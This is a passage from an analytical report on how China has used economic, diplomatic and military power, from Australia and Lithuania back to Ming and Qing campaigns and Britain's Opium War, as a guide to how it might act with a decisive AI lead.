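China is the largest trading partner of more than 120 countries, and it has often used that position to punish governments. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Coercive Diplomacy*, counted 152 cases of coercion over ten years, 100 against governments and 52 against companies. The count includes threats, boycotts and detentions as well as trade restrictions. The institute receives money from the Australian and American governments, and Beijing regards it as hostile.

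Australia has faced the broadest campaign. In April 2020 its government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China's ambassador told a newspaper that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. In May China suspended imports from four abattoirs and imposed an 80.5% tariff on barley. By the end of the year it had also restricted coal, wine, cotton, timber and lobsters, usually on technical grounds such as dumping or pests. Its tariffs on wine eventually reached 218%.

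That November the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances. Several were about criticism, including the call for an inquiry, statements about Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan, unfriendly news reports, and insults from members of parliament. Others were about Australian policies, such as excluding the Chinese company Huawei from the country's 5G network, rejecting Chinese investments, and passing a law against foreign interference. A government that satisfied every item would have had to restrain its newspapers and legislators and let Beijing influence its laws, though Beijing did not ask Australia to become less democratic in principle.

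Australia conceded very little. In September 2021 its treasurer said that exports of the targeted goods to China had fallen by A$5.4 billion over a year, while sales of those goods elsewhere had risen by A$4.4 billion. Barley growers found buyers in Saudi Arabia and coal miners found them in India, though winemakers had no comparable market. China never restricted iron ore, its most valuable import from Australia, because its steel mills could not replace it. Also in September 2021, Australia announced a plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. A new Australian government softened its tone in 2022, and China gradually removed the restrictions, lifting the last of them at the end of 2024. Australia kept the Huawei ban, the interference law and the submarine plan.

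Beijing can influence countries that barely trade with it by putting pressure on companies. Lithuania sold so little to China that an ordinary trade ban would hardly have hurt it. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius in November 2021 under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei", China blocked Lithuanian goods and then pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. China has since tried something similar in Panama. Chan reports that after American pressure led to the removal of a Hong Kong company from ports near the canal, Beijing summoned executives from Maersk and MSC, the shipping companies that had temporarily taken over.

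### Critics in exile

Freedom House, an American advocacy group, keeps a dataset of what it calls transnational repression, meaning governments' attempts to silence critics abroad. Its *Transnational Repression* (2022) explains the method. Researchers count physical incidents: killings, assaults, disappearances, forced returns, and detentions of more than 12 hours at the home government's request. They grade each source from 0 to 3 and exclude incidents graded 0 from the published data. They also score their confidence that the home government was responsible, giving one point each for a known campaign against the person or group, a political motive, and a clear means of carrying out the act.

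Freedom House attributes more incidents of transnational repression to China than to any other country. Its *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression* attributes 272 of the 1,219 incidents from 2014 to 2024, or 22%, to China. A year later the total had reached 1,375, according to Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan's *Collaboration and Resistance* (2026), and CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* puts China's share at 319. Much of China's increase probably comes from Thailand's deportation of 40 Uyghur men to China in February 2025, so a few group deportations can change a country's total substantially. The ranking also does not adjust for the number of emigrants, and China has far more than most of the other countries on the list.

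The true number of incidents is certainly higher. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* estimates that the recorded cases are a small fraction of the total. For spyware, online threats, cancelled passports and pressure on relatives, the researchers note only whether a government uses the tactic, not how often, so the count probably misses much of what China does. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries whom Beijing had targeted. Half said the authorities had questioned or intimidated their relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad.

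China usually needs another government's help to seize someone abroad. Across all perpetrators in the dataset, host governments assisted in 780 of 1,219 incidents up to 2024. Thailand sent back Uyghurs it was holding even though other countries had offered to take them, and a Thai deputy foreign minister said this avoided "retaliation from China". Malaysia later detained and expelled a Uyghur campaigner who was an American citizen, and New Eurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’* quotes an activist who blames Beijing.

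Most of the people Beijing pursues are Uyghurs, Tibetans, Hong Kong democrats, Falun Gong practitioners, political dissidents or supporters of Taiwanese independence. All challenge party rule or China's territorial claims. Beijing also pursues people who are not its citizens. It treats Taiwanese activists and elected officials as Chinese nationals, and in July 2026 an "Ethnic Unity Law" came into force that makes people and organisations outside China liable for undermining ethnic unity. The party may never try to enforce this law against most foreigners, but it has claimed the authority to do so.

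### What Beijing asks for

Other disputes follow a similar pattern. CIVICUS Lens describes the two from 2026.

| Country | What offended Beijing | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2010 | Nobel Peace Prize for the dissident Liu Xiaobo | frozen relations, obstacles to salmon exports | in 2016 Norway promised not to support actions that undermine China's core interests |
| Mongolia, 2016 | a visit by the Dalai Lama | suspended loan talks, new border fees | Mongolia said it would not invite him again |
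| South Korea, 2016–17 | an American missile-defence system | boycotts, a ban on group tours | Seoul kept the system but said it had no plans for more |
| Zambia, 2026 | Taiwanese activists at a digital rights conference | apparently diplomatic, from a major creditor | Zambia called off the conference |
| Argentina, 2026 | a Uyghur exile at a human rights conference | the ambassador contacted the government | Buenos Aires cancelled the venue, and the conference moved |

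Most of these demands were for silence about party rule or respect for China's claims. Beijing did not ask any of these governments to abolish elections or ban opposition parties. Norway's 2016 statement expressed respect for China's "social system" but did not promise to copy it.

South Korea's case fits neither category. Beijing wanted a say in how another country defended itself, which is a level-three demand. It did so out of concern for China's own security, because it thought the system's radar could see deep into China. Some of its grievances with Australia, such as the one about Huawei, also went beyond demanding silence and objected to a foreign government's decisions about its own security.

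Dependence on China explains much of the difference in outcomes. Mongolia, which sold most of its exports to China, gave in within weeks. Australia had other customers and an ally, so it could wait out the pressure, and did. If foreign governments refuse China's demands mainly because they can withstand the pressure, then demands that Australia now rejects would succeed once China had enough power.

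### Whether China exports its political system

The party did try to export its system under Mao. It sent money, weapons and instructors to communist insurgents across South-East Asia and to guerrillas in Africa, when China was one of the world's poorest countries. Deng Xiaoping ended most of this support around 1980 because it antagonised governments whose trade and friendship he wanted. The party's interest in exporting its system can therefore fade, though a later leadership could revive it.

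People who think China has resumed the practice point first to surveillance technology. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance and policing systems since 2008. Anthropic asserts that such exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent. The best statistical evidence comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023), which found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest, and that their institutions tended to get worse at about the same time. It did not find the same bias in purchases of AI from the United States.

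The party also teaches foreign officials. The Central Party School in Beijing helped fund a leadership school in Tanzania that opened in 2022 to train members of six ruling parties from southern and eastern Africa. *A Global South with Chinese Characteristics* (Yau, 2024) examines Chinese government files on 795 training courses for foreign officials and concludes that many promoted authoritarian methods of governing. At the United Nations, according to Carr and Köhler, China tries to place Chinese officials in senior posts and insert the party's principles into official texts. These principles put economic development ahead of individual political rights and reject foreign criticism of how a government rules.

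The contrary view is that China sells to governments that already want such tools. Leaders facing riots look for cameras, and Chinese companies offer cheap ones with loans. The timing that Beraja and colleagues found fits this account well. Democracies buy Chinese cameras too, mostly to fight crime, and American and European companies also sell surveillance equipment. Weiss (2019), in *A World Safe for Autocracy?*, argues that the party wants its own form of government to be safe and respected, but does not need other countries to share it. Xi said in 2017 that China would neither export its model nor ask other countries to copy it.

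The evidence suggests that buyers' demand drives most of these sales. They can still do harm, because a surveillance system can keep a dictator in power whether or not the seller cares about dictatorship. But the seller's motive matters for predicting what the party would do with more power. Teaching a willing Tanzanian official how the party disciplines its members is very different from forcing Norway to abolish its parliament, and nobody has documented an attempt at anything like that since Mao. The party would have some reason to prefer friendly autocrats, who are easier to bargain with in private than governments that answer to voters and a free press. But it also works comfortably with democracies that leave its core interests alone.

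### The comparison with the United States

The United States has a far larger military presence abroad than China. *U.S. Overseas Basing* (Nicastro and Tilghman, 2024) identified at least 128 American bases in at least 51 countries. American forces had used 68 of them for at least 15 years and had partial control over them, while their presence at the other 60 was newer or looser. Vine, Deppen and Bolger (2021), using a much broader definition, counted about 750 sites in 80 countries and colonies. According to their brief for the Quincy Institute, which favours a smaller American role abroad, bases helped the United States launch combat operations in at least 25 countries after 2001. The United States also has defence treaties with about 50 countries.

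American governments have tried to replace foreign governments much more often too. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018) counts 64 covert and six open American attempts between 1947 and 1989. Fewer than half of the covert attempts put the government Washington wanted into power. There is no equally thorough count for China, but one would include Mao's support for insurgents. It would also include the weapons China sent in the 1980s to the Khmer Rouge, who were fighting the government Vietnam had installed in Cambodia, and to the rebels fighting the Soviet-backed government of Afghanistan. In Cambodia and Afghanistan, China mainly wanted to weaken the Soviet Union and its allies, not to spread its own system. Since the Cold War ended, there has been no well-documented Chinese attempt to overthrow a foreign government by force. Beijing does interfere in politics abroad. A Canadian public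 inquiry found in 2025 that China had tried to influence the country's two previous general elections, though it concluded that foreign interference had not changed which party won.

Capability explains much of why China has fewer overseas bases than the United States. Nicastro and Tilghman found that the United States established 56 of its 68 long-standing bases during the Cold War, after the Second World War had left American forces across Europe and the Pacific. China had no ocean-going navy then and has not fought a war in decades. It also has less need for a base to threaten a distant country than the United States did in 1950. The Department of Defense says Chinese hackers have hidden inside American infrastructure, and that China could disrupt a gas pipeline for days or weeks. The department thinks the main purpose would be to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

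The party has tried to overthrow fewer governments since the Cold War than it did during it, and capability is a poor explanation for the decline. Arming rebels or bribing officers in a small country is cheap, and China is much richer today than when Mao paid for insurgencies. If the party attempted as much as it could afford, it would have made more attempts. One reason it has not is that it can usually get what it wants from whoever is in office. That reason would no longer apply if a government refused a demand the party considered essential, such as closing a rival AI laboratory.

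American experience also suggests that a power that loses its rival can keep fewer bases abroad but spread them across more countries. The United States closed dozens of bases after the Soviet Union collapsed because its leaders thought they needed fewer, but Vine and colleagues calculate that the remaining sites were spread across twice as many countries and colonies as before. At least 38 of these host places are not democracies, so Washington has often accepted cooperation from hosts without demanding that they share its political system.

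### Control without territory

China's present demands could lead to level four even if Beijing had no wish to annex land or spread communism. To enforce them now, China has to give up imports that its own consumers and factories want, persuade foreign police to arrest exiles, and find out what people are saying in thousands of places. It therefore concentrates on prominent offenders, some of which, like Australia, can withstand the pressure. If AI could follow political speech in every language and find a precise way to punish each offender, Beijing could enforce the same demands almost everywhere.

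If enforcement took less effort, Beijing would probably also demand more. An ambassador who now complains about one conference in Buenos Aires could object to every school textbook and every candidate for mayor. Brazilians might still vote, but no candidate who had criticised the party could safely win. China would not need soldiers in Brazil, and its leaders might sincerely believe they were only protecting their own country from slander and subversion.

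Delaney's argument about censorship implies that a party that felt completely safe might instead stop caring what foreigners said. The evidence gives this limited support. In 2010 China was growing fast and faced no serious threat to party rule, but it then punished Norway for six years over a prize that the Norwegian government did not award. It has since widened its legal claims over critics abroad. However, the party has always had powerful rivals, so this evidence doesn't show how it would treat criticism that could not harm it.

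## Imperial China when it was the strongest power in Asia

The party has always had powerful rivals, but some earlier rulers of China had few. For much of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and the first half of the Qing (1644–1911), no neighbour came close to China in population, revenue or soldiers. A Ming census in 1393 counted about 60 million people, when Korea and Vietnam had a few million each. The conduct of those emperors is the nearest thing to a test of how China uses its power without a local rival. The test is imperfect because the Mongols to the north could still invade, and they captured a Ming emperor in 1449.

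### The tributary system

China's neighbours dealt with it through what historians call the tributary system. Western scholars coined the name in the 1940s, and Chinese officials had no equivalent term. Kang's *East Asian International Relations* describes two main practices. In investiture, a new king asked the emperor to confirm his title. On tribute missions, the king's envoys travelled to the Chinese capital, bowed to the emperor, exchanged gifts and discussed business.

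The weaker side often profited from the tribute system. Ming emperors gave more valuable gifts than they received and let the envoys trade, so neighbours wanted to send more missions than the court wanted to host. In 1372 the first Ming emperor limited Korea and six other countries to one mission every three years. Japan mostly stayed outside the system, and only one of its rulers in this period accepted the title of king from China, in the early fifteenth century.

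Kings who acknowledged the emperor's higher rank largely governed themselves, choosing their own ministers, taxes and laws. This was a weak form of level three, in which neighbours deferred to China on status but seldom had to obey it on policy. How well the emperors respected this arrangement varied greatly.

### Vietnam, 1406–28

The early Ming emperors expanded southwards. In 1369 the first of them addressed Yunnan, now a province in China's south-west, as a foreign country, like Japan. By 1380 his court was saying that Yunnan had been Chinese territory since the Han dynasty, which had fallen more than a thousand years before, and he soon sent about 250,000 troops to take it. Wade (2004), in *The Zheng He Voyages*, found both descriptions in the court's records. The court made the historical claim only when the emperor was ready to invade. He also had a military motive, because a Mongol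 prince loyal to the previous dynasty held Yunnan.

The Hongwu emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty, left written instructions that his successors should never attack Vietnam, which he thought was not worth conquering. His son, the Yongle emperor, invaded it eight years after Hongwu's death. This is a reason to doubt that the Chinese Communist Party's repeated promises of peace would bind a future leader.

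Vietnam had been independent of China since the tenth century. In 1400 a minister named Hồ Quý Ly took the throne. Yongle backed a man who claimed to belong to the old royal family and sent him home in 1406 with a Chinese escort. Vietnamese troops killed the man, and Yongle invaded. Wade thinks Yongle had already planned the invasion and used the killing as a pretext.

According to Ming records, 800,000 men took part in the invasion, though the historian John Whitmore thinks 215,000 is more likely. About a tenth of them carried firearms. They captured both Vietnamese capitals in January 1407. The court heard claims of seven million Vietnamese dead, which was probably more than the entire population. Yongle had said he was acting for Vietnam's old dynasty, but his general organised a petition from Vietnamese supporters asking to join the empire, and Yongle made the country a province.

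By 1408 the Ming had set up 472 civil and military offices in Vietnam. The Ming taxed grain, imposed monopolies on salt, iron and fish, and sent 7,600 craftsmen, including gun-makers, to the Chinese capital. Rebellion began within a year or so. Lê Lợi, who led the last and largest revolt from 1418, captured Ming weapons in battle after battle until his army could fight the Chinese in the open. The Ming had therefore lost much of their lead in firearms within two decades. In 1427 Lê Lợi defeated a relief army, which lost about 70,000 men by one account. The Ming emperor at the time had already told his ministers that he wanted to end the war, and the last Chinese officials and soldiers left in early 1428. Three years later the emperor recognised Lê Lợi as Vietnam's ruler, after Lê Lợi sent him a humble letter.

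This is the clearest Ming example of level five. Yongle annexed a foreign kingdom that his father had treated as independent, and the Ming gave it up because of armed resistance and the cost of fighting it.

### Zheng He's fleets, 1405–33

Yongle also sent fleets through South-East Asia and across the Indian Ocean, most under Zheng He, a Muslim eunuch from Yunnan. The last of the seven main voyages ended in 1433. The missions had between 50 and 250 ships, and the largest carried 27,000 to 30,000 people, most of them soldiers and sailors.

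In 2004 a Chinese vice minister said that Zheng He had never occupied land, built a fortress or seized another country's wealth. Wade disputes this and calls the voyages gunboat diplomacy. At Palembang in Sumatra in 1407, the fleet fought a Chinese leader whom the court called a pirate, and it reported 5,000 dead. When Javanese forces killed 170 of Zheng He's men that year, Yongle demanded 60,000 ounces of gold in compensation and told the Javanese king to remember what had happened to Vietnam. In Sri Lanka, Zheng He stormed the royal city, captured the king and took him to China in 1411, and the Ming chose a replacement. In 1415 he intervened in what was probably a civil war in northern Sumatra. The fleets also kept garrisoned depots there and at Malacca.

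Wade's evidence for these episodes is good, because most of it comes from the Ming court. Some of his other examples are much weaker, such as massacres described in a novel of 1597. He also infers coercion from the number of South-East Asian rulers who visited China, because such visits were very unusual. But some rulers had good reasons to go willingly. Malacca's ruler, for example, gained a protector against Siam and Java. Tan Ta Sen, of the International Zheng He Society in Singapore, rejects Wade's view of the admiral as a coloniser. Education About Asia lists several possible motives for the voyages, including trade, prestige and a search for allies against the Timurid Empire in Central Asia.

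Wade may be right about the violence, but he agrees that the Ming wanted control of ports and trade routes, not territory. They had the means to take more. Wade notes that the Dutch East India Company sent 181 ships to Asia between 1602 and 1620, with an average of 111 to 162 people on each. A single large Ming fleet carried about as many people as the company sent in those 18 years. By 1619 the Dutch had conquered Jakarta and made it the capital of a colonial empire, whereas the Ming withdrew their fleets despite having more men and no naval rival in the region.

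The voyages ended for several reasons. Their patron, Yongle, had died in 1424. They were very expensive and competed for money with the defence of the northern frontier. Civil officials had also opposed them for decades as a wasteful project of the court eunuchs. A Ming record from 1445 describes the capture of three Javanese traders on their way to Siam. Wade takes this as a sign that China was still trying to control regional trade, but one arrest is weak evidence of that.

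### Korea in the 1590s

In 1592 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the ruler of Japan, invaded Korea with about 160,000 men and planned to go on to China. The Ming eventually sent more than 100,000 troops to fight alongside the Koreans. The war killed very large numbers of Korean civilians, though historians have no reliable total. After Hideyoshi died in 1598, the Japanese withdrew. The last Ming troops left by 1600, and China took no territory.

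The Ming fought in Korea because a Japanese army there would have threatened China, as most Koreans at the time understood. The emperor had a large army in a ruined country that depended on him, but he left its king on the throne. Korea was already loyal, and a hostile occupation would have been very expensive and lost the Ming an ally.

The Ming dynasty was less restrained towards people it considered its own subjects. In 1600 some of the generals who had served in Korea crushed a revolt by the hereditary chief of Bozhou, in south-western China. The Ming abolished his domain and put its land under ordinary officials.

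### Korea in 1637

The Manchus, a people from north-east of the Ming empire, invaded Korea in 1627 and again in the winter of 1636. Before the second invasion, their ruler, Hong Taiji, had declared himself emperor of a new dynasty, the Qing, and Korean envoys had refused to honour him at the ceremony. Estimates of his army's size range from roughly 30,000 to more than 100,000. The Korean king surrendered in early 1637 after a siege of about six weeks.

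The Qing emperor Hong Taiji made Korea's king break with the Ming, hand over two sons as hostages, pay heavy tribute and supply troops for Qing campaigns. The Manchus also carried off many thousands of captives. But Korea kept its king, officials and land.

At the time, Hong Taiji had a good reason not to annex Korea, because he needed his soldiers to fight the Ming. By the 1680s the Qing ruled all of China, and that reason was gone. They could then have annexed Korea fairly easily, but for two centuries they didn't, even though educated Koreans despised them as barbarians and went on using the Ming calendar. The Qing got regular tribute missions and a quiet frontier, and evidently wanted little else from Korea.

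### The destruction of the Zunghars

The Zunghars were western Mongols who built a powerful state in what is now northern Xinjiang. They had been fighting the Qing over Mongolia and Tibet since 1690. By the 1750s a succession struggle had divided them, and in 1755 the Qianlong emperor sent in about 50,000 troops, who met little resistance.

Qianlong first planned to rule the Zunghars indirectly through four separate khans. Then Amursana, a Zunghar prince who had helped the Qing invade and wanted to rule all the Zunghars himself, rebelled. Qianlong ordered his commanders to kill the able-bodied men and give many of the women and children to other peoples. Wei Yuan, a nineteenth-century Chinese historian, estimated that 40% of the Zunghars died of smallpox, the Qing army killed 30% and 20% fled. Modern historians often put the Zunghar population before the war at around 600,000, so about 400,000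 people may have died. These figures are rough, but the Zunghars ceased to exist as a people with a state. The historian Peter Perdue calls this a genocide (cited in Hui 2018, *When Anti-Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism*).

By 1759 the Qing had also conquered the oasis towns to the south. They called the whole region Xinjiang, or "new frontier", and later made it a province. They did not annex the Kazakhs or the Central Asian cities further west, which sent tribute instead. Those lands were far away and their rulers posed no danger to Beijing.

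| Case | China's lead | What it took | What it left alone | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1406–28 | large, with better firearms at first | the whole country, for 20 years | Vietnam's independence after 1428 | armed resistance |
| Zheng He, 1405–33 | overwhelming at sea | tribute, depots, some client rulers | almost all territory | cost and opposition at court |
| Korea, 1592–1600 | large over Korea, but not over Japan | nothing | a dependent ally | cost, and Korean loyalty |
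| Korea, 1637 | large over Korea, but not over the Ming | tribute, troops, hostages | Korea's throne and land | the Ming war, then lack of interest |
| Zunghars, 1755–59 | overwhelming once they were divided | all of Xinjiang | lands further west | distance, and lack of a threat |

### Kang's long peace

David Kang, who co-wrote the paper that found the party's stated aims are limited, became known for a similar claim about imperial China. In *East Asia before the West* (2010), he counts only two large-scale conflicts between China and its main neighbours, Korea, Vietnam and Japan, from 1368 to 1841: the Ming invasion of Vietnam and Hideyoshi's invasion of Korea. He thinks the peace held because all four states shared Confucian ideas and accepted a ranking with China at the top, whereas European states claimed to be equals and fought constantly.

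Kang's best evidence is the stability of China's borders. China and Vietnam marked out a frontier in 1079 and agreed on essentially the same one in their 1999 treaty. Kang says the Yalu River has divided China from Korea since 1034. His later work uses more systematic data. *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,200 entries on war and other violence involving Vietnam and China.

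The border with Korea was less settled than Kang suggests. As Hui points out, the Ming tried to recover northern Korea in 1388. The Korean court sent an army to resist, but its general turned back, overthrew the king and founded a dynasty that became a faithful tributary. The Ming did not pursue the claim.

A larger difficulty is how Kang counts wars. He started from a Chinese military chronology that lists 672 wars for the period, according to *International Relations Discovers the Chinese Tribute System* (Hansen 2011). A later edition that Hui used lists 831. Kang selected six major wars from the chronology, only two of them between states he classes as Confucian. He attributes most of China's other wars to its relations with nomads, who rejected Confucian culture.

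The Manchus do not fit this division between Confucian states and nomads. Kang counts them as nomads when they conquer China and invade Korea, but treats the Qing empire they founded as the leader of his Confucian order. If they were Confucian, as Hui argues, those wars were fought between Confucian powers, and the order was less peaceful than Kang claims. But a shared Confucian culture cannot explain the long peace between Qing China and Korea if the Manchus were not Confucian. Hansen, who admires Kang's book, also doubts the division, because several peoples from the north learned to use the tributary system within a few years.

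The choice of dates can have a similar effect. *The Rise and Fall of the Confucian Long Peace* (Gigante, Stone and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset covering 1598 to 1894. That period starts at the end of one great war over Korea and stops at the start of another, so some of the peace comes from the choice of dates. It is still remarkable that China and Japan went nearly three centuries without a war.

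Hui, in *East Asia’s Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, argues instead that peace came when each dynasty learned that campaigns in Vietnam or Korea could empty the treasury and drive peasants to revolt, and then settled for polite fictions about family ties between rulers. Vietnam after 1428 fits this account well, as does the Qing invasion of Vietnam in 1788, which aimed to restore a deposed king and was defeated within months.

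The two explanations have different implications for a China with transformative AI. If peace came from shared ideas about rank, it might survive a great increase in Chinese power. If it came from the difficulty of conquest, a technology that made conquest easy would end it. Korea after 1637 is the most useful case for choosing between them, because the Qing had beaten it quickly and the two courts did not respect each other. Neither explanation accounts very well for the peace that followed. The simplest explanation is that Korea obeyed and the Qing were satisfied with that.

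### Power and strategy

Alastair Iain Johnston studied Ming policy towards the Mongols in *Cultural Realism* (1995) and found two sets of ideas in Chinese texts. One was a Confucian preference for winning people over by good government, which had little effect on decisions. The other treated conflict as normal and enemies as dangerous, and recommended attacking whenever China was strong enough. Ming rulers followed the second set of ideas, shifting from offensives to walls and bargaining as the dynasty weakened.

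In *Harmony and War*, Wang (2010) reached a similar conclusion about both the Ming and the Song dynasty (960–1279) but explained it differently. Johnston thinks Chinese leaders learned this way of thinking from their own strategic tradition, whereas Wang thinks any state in their position would have behaved similarly. Wang's argument is related to offensive realism, John Mearsheimer's theory that great powers seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure of others' intentions.

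The historical record may also make imperial China look more peaceful than it was. Paul Jakov Smith, reviewing Wang's book, observes that the Confucian scholars who governed China also wrote its history and played down war.

Wang explains fairly well why the early Ming attacked and the later Ming built walls, but he explains particular wars less well. Ian Sundstrom, reviewing the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, notes that Yongle invaded Vietnam partly out of fury at Hồ Quý Ly, while some Song emperors fought to win support at home or to prove themselves. China was stronger than its opponent in each case, but its strength only gave the emperor the opportunity to attack. The timing of Ming policy also fits Wang's theory only loosely. The Ming took more than 20 years to adjust to their weakness in the mid-sixteenth century, and launched ten offensives during a period that Wang calls defensive.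 Confucian ideas sometimes encouraged war, too. In the 1540s a weak Ming court decided to attack the Mongols partly because it found it intolerable that barbarians held land that had once been Chinese.

The theory also doesn't easily explain why strong emperors sometimes chose not to expand. The Qing did not annex Korea even at the height of their power, and the Ming abandoned the largest fleet in the world. Wang could answer that these choices saved money for more dangerous frontiers. If so, greater power led to expansion only where an emperor saw a threat or something he wanted.

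### The Qing as an empire among others

Perdue's *China Marches West* (2005) treats the Qing as one of several expanding empires of the time, including Russia. He argues that competition between the Qing and the Zunghars drove both to raise taxes, make maps, buy guns and seek allies. The Qing's treaties with Russia in 1689 and 1727 also helped deprive the Zunghars of outside support.

For decades, the Qing's difficulty in supplying its armies protected the Zunghars. Qing armies could stay on the steppe for only about three months before their food ran out, so a defeated enemy could retreat and recover. By the 1750s, officials could buy grain in the growing markets of north-western China and send it forward through a chain of depots. This let Qianlong finish a war that his grandfather could not, and the dynasty annexed the Zunghars' land and killed them in large numbers. It is the best example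 in Chinese history of what a dynasty did when a practical limit on its expansion disappeared.

Perdue explains the conquests that Kang treats as marginal. But Perdue wrote about Central Eurasia, and competition with the Zunghars does not explain why the same emperors were content with tribute from Korea and Siam. The two accounts together suggest a more plausible pattern than either does alone. Strong Chinese dynasties usually tolerated neighbours that accepted a lower rank and posed no threat, but could be merciless to a rival that might become equally powerful. Yongle's annexation of Vietnam is the main exception.

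### What carries over to the party

Apart from Mongolia and the areas lost to Russia, the PRC's claims closely follow the lands the Qing governed, such as Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan. The PRC does not claim Korea, Vietnam or Siam, which only sent tribute. This suggests that party leaders have inherited the old distinction between territory and tributaries.

The distinction is weaker than it looks, because emperors could easily use ancient rule to justify conquest, as they did in Yunnan and Vietnam. In the 2000s, state-backed Chinese historians described Koguryo, an ancient kingdom that covered much of Manchuria and northern Korea, as part of Chinese history, and South Korea protested. Beijing has not claimed any Korean land on this basis, but a future government could use the historians' arguments to do so.

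The largest conquests were Manchu, which makes them weaker evidence about the Chinese. The Ming, whose rulers were Han Chinese, never held Xinjiang, Mongolia or Tibet, and the Manchus had an interest in steppe politics that a Han dynasty might not have shared. But the Manchus conquered Xinjiang with Chinese grain and taxes, and Han emperors had taken Yunnan and tried to keep Vietnam. The party also treats the Qing as a legitimate Chinese dynasty and its conquests as China's rightful territory, so it cannot easily disown how the Qing acquired that territory.

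The change in ideology is a better reason for caution. Kang says that the tributary system will never return and that few people now see China as the centre of civilisation. An emperor who claimed to rule everything under heaven could be satisfied when an envoy knelt to him. The party claims to represent a nation among legally equal nations, so it can't openly demand such deference, and ritual would not give it the technology, minerals or security it wants. In a 1996 study of Mao's strategy, Johnston argued that the older habit of treating enemies as implacable had survived the revolution. If he is right, the party may have kept the emperors' approach to rivals but not the ceremony that let weaker neighbours coexist with them.

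The party also cares more than the Qing did about what foreigners say. The Qing executed Chinese writers for disloyal words but tolerated a Korean court that privately thought them barbarians. The party has punished Norway over a Nobel Peace Prize and pursued exiles in dozens of countries. A modern Korea that deferred to Beijing but kept its own opinions might therefore have less freedom than Korea had after it surrendered to the Qing in 1637.

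## Britain and the United States after they industrialised

Imperial China had more people, soldiers and revenue than its neighbours, but it usually fought them with similar technology. Transformative AI would give the Chinese Communist Party a different kind of lead, closer to the one Britain gained from steam engines and factories. The main objection to the peaceful reading of Chinese history is that states want more once they can take more, and the histories of Britain and the United States help test it. In 1895 the United States had fewer than 30,000 soldiers and no large overseas colony. By 1899 it held Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, and was fighting Filipinos who wanted independence. Panickssery raised this example against his own argument.

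### The size of the two leads

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing. *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (kwharbaugh, 2005) reproduces Bairoch's figures from a book by the historian Paul Kennedy.

| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 | 1928 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.3 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 | 9.9 |
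| United States | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 | 39.3 |
| China | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | – | – |

A country's total output is a poor guide to whether it can coerce others. In 1830 China still made three times as much as Britain, mostly by hand, but about ten years later it lost a war to a British force that never exceeded about 12,000 men. Britain's advantage was in a few technologies that were important for fighting on coasts and rivers. A country with a decisive lead in AI might likewise be able to coerce others without having the world's largest economy.

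### What steam did in the Opium War

British merchants made fortunes by smuggling Indian opium into China. In 1839 Lin Zexu, the emperor's commissioner in Canton, confiscated and destroyed their stocks. Britain sent a fleet to China, then a country of about 400 million people, to demand compensation, freer trade and an island base. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures' *Hostilities*, the force that arrived in June 1840 had 16 warships with 540 guns, four armed steamers, 28 transports and troopships, and about 4,000 fighting men.

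Sailing warships could already bombard a Chinese port, but they struggled to go far up a river because they needed deep water and a helpful wind. Steamers did not have this problem. The best known was the Nemesis, an iron paddle steamer owned by the East India Company. It was 184 feet long but needed only six feet of water, according to The Victorian Web, and it carried half the crew of a sailing warship of similar tonnage. Steamers towed the big sailing ships into range of Chinese forts, landed troops and chased war junks into the shallows. In January 1841 the Nemesis joined an attack on the forts at Chuanbi, which guarded the approach to Canton. The battle lasted about an hour, and the British killed perhaps 500 Chinese and had 38 wounded.

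The Qing court rejected the terms its negotiator had accepted after that defeat and held out while the British captured one coastal city after another. In the summer of 1842 the fleet, which now had ten steamers, went up the Yangtze and took Zhenjiang, 150 miles from the sea. The Grand Canal, which carried much of Beijing's grain, crosses the river there. Britain could now threaten the capital's food supply without marching on the city, and China signed a treaty within six weeks.

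An official British report of 1847 counted 69 British dead and 451 wounded in combat in the First Opium War, and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000. Disease killed far more of the British force than combat did, including 448 in the second half of 1840 alone. Britain also recovered much of what it spent. Under the Treaty of Nanking, China paid about 20 million silver dollars, of which 12 million covered the cost of the war, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures' *The First Unequal Treaty*.

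Technology only partly explains the result. *Imperialism and War Technology* summarises the historian Daniel Headrick's case that new technology gave Europeans the means to conquer so much so quickly, but notes that some historians think technology made no difference. An account from the Hoover Institution blames incompetent Chinese generals as well as inferior weapons. Lin had also reported early defeats to the emperor as victories. The British were much weaker away from the water. In May 1841 thousands of villagers near Canton surrounded a detachment of Indian soldiers whose muskets would not fire in the rain, and other British troops had to rescue them. Steam power had made it easier to attack China, but governing the country would still have needed an enormous army.

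Britain did not try to govern China. The treaty opened five ports to British trade and fixed China's customs duties, and Hong Kong was the only land Britain kept. Britain agreed to return Zhoushan, a more attractive island that its troops had occupied, which annoyed some commentators in London. Later treaties exempted foreigners from Chinese law. Apart from Hong Kong, this was a limited form of level four, because a distant state dictated China's trade policy and part of its legal system while the emperor stayed on his throne.

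### Informal empire

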